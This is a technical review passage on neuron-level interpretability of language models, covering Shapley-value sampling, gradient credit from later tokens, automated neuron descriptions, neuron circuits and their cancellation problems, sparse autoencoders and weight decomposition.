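Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring the model's performance with every subset of its neurons. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 2¹⁴³³⁶ subsets of neurons, a number with over 4,300 digits. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the neurons and average the results.

Ghorbani and Zou did this for image classifiers. They use "neuron" to mean a filter, whose output covers a whole image, and they removed filters by replacing their outputs with their means. In a network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter. They reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by continuing to sample a filter only while it was unclear whether it was among the 100 most important. They saved about another factor of ten by treating contributions as zero once so many filters were missing that the network no longer worked.

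In Inception-v3, a larger classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses similar sampling shortcuts. These shortcuts are good at finding the most important units, but they save computation by leaving the other units' values imprecise, and many predictable neurons may be among those units.

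Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a large mixture-of-experts language model. They estimated Shapley values for its 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing all the other experts in that layer had little effect.

Removing the 70 experts with the lowest arithmetic scores lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Many experts therefore contribute little to these problems, even as a group.

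The study used 1,000 random orders and took almost nine days on one A100 GPU. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1,800 times as many neurons as Mixtral has experts, so the same number of orders would take about 44 years at the same speed. A smaller model would run faster, but single neurons have smaller effects than experts, so measuring them takes more text. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions don't show whether two units have overlapping functions. That requires measuring pairs, which they left for later work.

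Even with unlimited computing power, Shapley values would be hard to interpret, because much of a neuron's value would describe what it adds to models that barely work. In half of all random orders, a neuron is added to a model that is missing more than half of its other neurons. Llama-3.1-8B already performed badly when Cherilyn and Safaai deleted the least important half of its neurons.

Arora and colleagues look for a good ranking of components instead of dividing a total among them. At each training step, their method picks a random number k and softly keeps the k components with the highest scores, while mixing the others' activations with those from a different input. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. This produces a single ranking meant to work for every k. In tests that included Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward neurons, the top-ranked components generally preserved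 more of the model's preference for the right answer than those chosen by competing methods.

Such a ranking is useful for finding a small set of neurons that can do a task, but a low rank doesn't show that a neuron does nothing. If either of two neurons is enough for the task, the best ranking could put one near the top and the other near the bottom. Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, but other neurons may be able to do part of the same work.

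### Credit from later tokens

All these methods also depend on which predictions count as the neuron's effect. A neuron's output is added to the residual stream at one token, but attention heads at later tokens can read it. During training, d therefore combines gradients from the next token's prediction and from every later prediction that uses that output.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied how models learn features that don't help to predict the immediate next token. Their features are directions in the residual stream rather than neurons. For a feature at a given layer and token, they split the training gradient exactly into three parts:

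- The direct part passes through the residual stream at that point to the next token's prediction.
- The pre-cached part passes through the same point and then through attention to later predictions.
- The shared part doesn't pass through that point at all. It still affects the feature because the model uses the same weights at every token, so whatever it learns for one position also operates at the others.

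The researchers trained a model, located a feature in it, and repeated the training run from the same starting weights. At every step of the second run, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form.

They tested this on a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. They counted a square as useless at a given moment if changing the colour of its piece would not change which next moves were legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's total influence. A positive number means the part helped the model represent the square.

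| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

As expected, the direct part had no clear influence on useless squares. The model learned them from the other two parts and represented them less accurately than useful ones. These results come from one training run and 16 central squares, so the exact effect sizes could differ in another model.

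The researchers also trained small language models on children's stories, with and without the gradients that flow between tokens. Blocking those gradients raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats, which roughly doubles perplexity, but hardly affected how well the models represented parts of speech and other grammatical features. In the normal models, later predictions did help form a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

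Retraining a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the researchers estimated the balance from ablations. They removed one feature at one token, then divided the total KL divergence on later predictions by the KL divergence on the next prediction. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code or the formal structure of text. These ratios describe only the finished model, and the features came from a sparse autoencoder, so the results don't show how common such effects are among neurons.

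*ADAG* (2026) calculated how much each feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the score of the correct next token. In the model's first layer, the neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier token more than half the time.

An experimenter who judges a neuron only by its effect on the next prediction can therefore miss most of what it does. The experiment on the word after "an" concerned only that one prediction, so zeroing neurons only at the last token was appropriate. An experimenter can measure a neuron's full contribution by ablating it at every token and measuring the loss on the whole text. Ablating it at one token at a time and recording the loss on each later token would show how far its effects reach.

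The shared part of the gradient may also explain why some neurons seem to respond to unrelated texts. A neuron that is useful in one context can also be active in others, because its input weights are the same in every context. If its activity in those other contexts doesn't affect any prediction, training does little to remove it. The texts that activate the neuron most may therefore include many where it has no effect, and a researcher could find a clearer pattern by looking only at texts where ablating it changes the loss.

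## What a neuron-by-neuron explanation can and cannot capture

An attribution method gives each neuron a number, but an explanation is usually a sentence, such as "active on years". Large models have far too many neurons for people to explain each one, so researchers have other language models write the sentences and test how well the sentences predict the neurons' activations. A sentence can predict a neuron's activations well without describing how the neuron affects the model's output.

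### Describing neurons automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that most later work follows. They used GPT-4 to write and test descriptions of all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL.

In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picked the five that activated each neuron most. They gave GPT-4 those five excerpts, with the neuron's activation at each token, and had it write a short description of the neuron. To test the description, they gave GPT-4 only that description and some text, and had it predict the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

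This score measures predictability, as R² does, but the predictor is a sentence instead of a regression on other neurons. Predictions that have a correlation of r with a neuron's activations explain at most r² of their variance, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to at most 64% and 0.5 to at most 25%.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) quotes a description of some neurons as active on "five or six different things with no discernible pattern".

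Later methods allow for this by giving each neuron several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model split a rough description into separate conditions, group them by meaning, and revise each group's description based on its score. It found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The average score in the layers tested ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, so even at the top of that range the descriptions left more than half of the variance unexplained. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because *NeuronScope* scores each description on texts that belong to its own meaning.

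Scores from different studies are generally hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that choices in the procedure account for most of the variation in these scores. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) adds that a high score may reflect the skill of the model that predicts the activations as well as the quality of the description.

### Testing the descriptions

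In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fitted its description, and only 50% of the text that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003".

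A description can get a high score despite such errors because the original score used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but five random excerpts will almost never contain that number, so the score will probably be perfect. The test by Huang and colleagues may also be somewhat harsh, because it counted any positive activation as a response, whereas GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest activations.

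A second test examined whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. For each of several concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a description of that concept had scored, then swapped the activations of the top-ranked ones. On most tasks, this had no more effect than swapping the activations of random neurons.

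Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% by this correlation accounted for about 80% of the effect. Much of the problem seems to lie in the descriptions, since activations did help locate neurons that the model used.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected. This is weak evidence against a role for single neurons, because hundreds of other neurons may still have encoded the original year. Ahmad and colleagues later found much larger effects from one or two neurons when models judged whether statements were true.

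### The same description for different effects

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) distinguished between information that neurons encode and information that the model uses. A test that compares a neuron's description only with its activations concerns encoded information. Two neurons with the same activations get the same description and score regardless of their write directions, even though the neurons are interchangeable if those directions are equal and cancel each other if they are opposite.

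A description can score well on each neuron yet miss what the neurons contribute together. In the cancelling pair from earlier, the activations are *a* + *s* and *a*. A description that captured *a* perfectly would have a correlation of 0.995 with the first neuron and 1 with the second. But it would omit *s*, which is all the pair contributes to the layer's output because *a* cancels.

Neurons that respond to the same thing can have different functions. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that a neuron described as responding to numerical values could detect a number if it is in the first layer, but compare two numbers if it is in a middle layer.

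Some newer methods therefore describe a unit's effect on the output as well as the inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) bases its descriptions on the tokens that become more likely when the experimenter strengthens a unit, or on the tokens that the unit's write direction favours most. These descriptions captured the unit's effect better than descriptions based on its inputs, and combining the two gave the best results overall.

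In the middle layers, a unit's write direction alone is a poor guide to its effect on the output because later layers transform what it writes. *From Input to Output* (2026) studies the directions learned by sparse autoencoders and measures how intervening on a direction, in texts where it is already active, changes the scores of possible next tokens. This test seems sensible for neurons too, but a list of favoured tokens would still miss an entropy neuron, which changes the model's confidence without favouring any particular token.

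A description of a neuron's inputs can also fail because it uses too little context. *ADAG* traced the activations of 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Neurons may still be the right parts of a model to study even if descriptions of single neurons are poor. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for how a model performs a task. Researchers have often built circuits from the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits can be as small as those built from sparse autoencoders.

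They studied how Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the margin m is the difference between the two scores. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. In each test, they set the neurons outside the circuit to their mean activations and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

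where m(none) is the margin with every candidate neuron at its mean. A second measure, completeness, is the same fraction when they ablate only the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness matters for redundant neurons, because a spare copy outside the circuit could keep performing the task after the circuit is gone.

Two changes made the neuron circuits small. One was that Arora and colleagues used the activations that W_down takes as input, rather than the coordinates of the layer's output y used in earlier comparisons. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which acts on each activation separately and so makes individual activations natural units. W_down then mixes the activations, and nothing in the architecture favours one coordinate of y over a mixture of coordinates.

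Their other change was to choose neurons with a method called RelP instead of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes through the model and gave noisy estimates, while RelP needs only one pass. RelP multiplies each activation by a modified gradient that treats three quantities as constants: the divisor in normalisation, the factor 1/(1 + e^(−x)) in SiLU, and the attention weights. It also halves the gradient where the layer multiplies SiLU(g) by z. Without the halving, each factor would get full credit for the product, and the total credit would be twice the output.

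With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron once for each position in a text where it appears. The researchers ran the final tests on the original model, so errors in RelP could lead to a poor choice of neurons but could not inflate the measured faithfulness.

They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question contained 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of another state.

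Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions. The neuron's automatically generated description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", which covers when the neuron is active but omits that it helps the model name a capital.

These results show that small sets of neurons can account for some behaviours, and that some of those neurons are easy to interpret. The 23 neurons were chosen for their clear descriptions, so they aren't evidence that most neurons in a circuit are easy to interpret. The other 234 could include useful neurons with no role that anyone can name.

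### Neurons selective for a kind of task

A set of neurons can have a clear role even if the individual neurons do not. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons. They then replaced those neurons' activations with ones from an altered version of the problem and measured the fall in accuracy on every other task.

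| Source of the neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The language neurons were by far the most selective. When these neurons were removed, the models still reasoned well but made grammatical mistakes. The sets of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average within a domain and 3.0% between domains.

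The experiment can be used to identify a broad role for unexplained neurons, because it doesn't require a description of each one. But it cannot distinguish, for example, a neuron in the language set that detects plurals from one that cancels another neuron's error. It also doesn't test whether other neurons predict the selected ones.

### Circuits that look faithful because of cancellation

Keeping a small circuit and ablating everything else is a weaker test than it seems, because the ablated parts may cancel one another. Suppose 100 neurons give a model a margin of 6 for the right answer, with 53 each adding 1 and 47 each subtracting 1. An experimenter keeps six of the helpful neurons as the circuit. The other 94 consist of 47 that help and 47 that hurt, so ablating them leaves the margin at 6.

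The table compares this model with one in which six neurons do all the work and the other 94 have no effect.

| Neurons ablated | Margin if the other 94 cancel | Margin if the other 94 do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| The other 94 | 6 | 6 |
| The six in the circuit | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other 94 with probability one half | Usually between 1 and 11 | 6 |
| The 47 helpful ones outside the circuit | −41 | 6 |

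Both circuits have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. But in the first model, any six of the 53 helpful neurons would have done equally well, so the circuit reveals little about how the model works. Testing on new sentences doesn't help if the same neurons cancel on those too.

The last two rows show how to tell the models apart. In a stochastic test, the experimenter ablates random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit. In an adversarial test, an optimisation procedure searches for the subset whose removal does the most harm. This search must be restricted, for example to a single subset for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it can exploit random noise in individual texts and break even a correct circuit.

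Arora and colleagues tested their circuits by ablating all the remaining neurons together, so cancellation might have contributed to the high faithfulness, though nobody appears to have shown that it did. Their procedure adds neurons in order of attribution instead of searching for a set that cancels, which makes accidental cancellation less likely. In the first model above, adding all 53 helpful neurons this way would raise faithfulness to almost 9, so a value that climbs far above 1 as the circuit grows would be a warning sign of cancellation.

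The objection is weaker against the study of task domains, which measured the harm from ablating the selected neurons and did not claim that those neurons could do the tasks alone.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined whether a model uses the same circuit each time it performs a task, and whether that circuit matters more for its own task than for others. The researchers extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models, once with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the units and once with single neurons. For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept in at least half of its examples.

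The table shows results for a version of integrated gradients. "Reuse" is the median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. The last column shows the average extra drop in accuracy when the researchers ablated a task's own circuit instead of another task's.

| Units | Reuse across examples | Extra harm from a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
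| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Whole layers recur in almost every example because almost every task needs them. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but most of their neurons change from one example to the next. The contrast was similar with RelP, with 4.5% reuse for neurons and 26.8 points of extra harm.

Interchangeable neurons might explain the low reuse, if small differences between examples determine which of them rank highest. Noise might also explain it. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000, far more than the 200 that sufficed for verb agreement, so most of them may have had effects too small to rank reliably. Even 3.9% of such a circuit is about 900 to 1,400 neurons. Ablating the recurring neurons harmed most tasks, so there seems to be a stable core.

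The choice of attribution method also greatly changed which neurons were included in a circuit. For the same task and model, the neuron circuits from the two methods had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16. A claim that a neuron belongs to a task's circuit is therefore incomplete without the name of the method.

In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of directions from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as circuits made of neurons, and only slightly more consistent.

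### Groups, directions and parameter components

Researchers have proposed several larger or more flexible units of explanation, which differ in how they handle predictable neurons. The table compares them on two simple cases. In the first, two neurons have the same activation and write direction. The second is the cancelling pair, whose combined output is only s. The comparison is based on how the methods work in principle, not on experiments with such pairs.

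| Unit | Duplicate neurons | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Two identical descriptions | Two nearly identical descriptions that omit s |
| Group with similar inputs and effects | One group | Two groups with opposing effects |
| Direction in the activations | One direction | One direction for *a*, with s probably lost |
| Parameter component | One component | One component that writes s |

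*ADAG* groups neurons automatically. It treats two neurons as similar only if similar input tokens activate them and they favour similar output tokens. It requires both because neurons with similar inputs often had opposite effects. With 64 groups, almost none of the pairs within a group had fully opposing effects, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs under simpler clustering methods.

A language model then describes each group's inputs and effects separately. On the questions about state capitals, its descriptions of the inputs predicted the real attributions about as well as people's descriptions did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. Its descriptions of the effects did better than people's, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. However, the researchers generated several candidate descriptions for each group and kept the best one, which favours the model.

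Grouping makes sense for duplicates and for the neurons that respond to "an". But it would separate a cancelling pair, which would hide that each neuron's role is to offset the other. The 64 groups are also not very distinct. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a value near 0 means that a typical neuron is about as close to another group as to its own. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand, and neurons that belong together on one set of questions may not belong together on another.

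Each direction that a sparse autoencoder learns can involve many neurons, so one direction can represent several neurons that always rise and fall together. But the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately on average, which does little to preserve small differences between neurons. For the cancelling pair, a single direction explains 99.75% of the variance but loses almost all of *s*. An autoencoder trained on the layer's output would avoid this particular error, because *a* has already cancelled there.

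The directions also leave some of the activations unexplained, and the directions an autoencoder finds depend on how many the researcher allows. With more directions, it often replaces a general one with several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. Removing a direction, as Oskin did, also simultaneously tests every neuron that writes along it.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

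*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, expresses each of a model's weight matrices as a sum of simple matrices called components. Each component reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. In W_down, a component can read a combination of neurons, such as the difference between the two activations in the cancelling pair, which equals s.

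The method trains a second network to estimate how important each component is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training keeps the total importance as low as possible while requiring the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when unimportant components are weakened. A component with an importance of 0 may be removed completely, and one with 0.3 may be reduced to 30% of its strength.

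The predictions must hold under many combinations of these changes, some random and some chosen by an adversary. If two components can be removed together but not separately, the method has to treat both as important. Ordinary circuit tests lack this protection against cancellation. The requirement also discourages feature splitting, and quadrupling the number of available components did not increase the number that the method used.

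Braun and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. On average, the model needed 205 of the roughly 10,000 components in use to process a token, and many components had a recognisable role. But the explanation was far from complete. Keeping only the components with an importance above 0.1 raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.95 nats, which the original model had reached after about 11% of its training.

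Protection against adversaries was also limited. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination and 25.3 nats after 160 steps, when the predictions no longer resembled the originals. The researchers note that complete robustness may not be desirable, but it remains unclear how much robustness a correct decomposition should have and whether the method works on models of practical size.

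### Effective and helpful weights

Even when the units are easy to interpret, the connections between them can be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, examined every direct connection in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 learned features that were easier to interpret, then calculated how strongly each token, position and feature acts on the others and on the output. Because these connections all share a narrow residual stream, some exist only as side effects of others.

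The researchers call a connection effective if removing it changes the model's predictions, and helpful if removing it raises the loss. This distinction parallels the one between KL divergence and loss for neurons. For example, the model's strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, the connection can only make predictions worse, though other connections outweigh it almost completely.

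Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. An explanation that selects connections by effectiveness alone would therefore include some harmful ones. The same could be true of neurons ranked by KL divergence or by the loss proxy.

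Pruning did not make the model simple enough to read. Writing out every connection separately had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million, so the 30% left after pruning was still nearly 100 million. In a random sample, almost half of the connections were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of them might account for 90% of the total benefit, but measuring the helpfulness of every connection took too much computation even in this tiny model.

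They also found a case of near-perfect cancellation, which was only hypothetical in the earlier example of two neurons. One feature received information about a token's position in the text both directly and through attention. The two inputs were almost mirror images (slope −0.993, R² 0.91), so their sum was roughly constant. Someone who looked only at the largest direct connections to this feature would conclude that it tracks position, but its strong activations occur only on line breaks, mostly in computer code.
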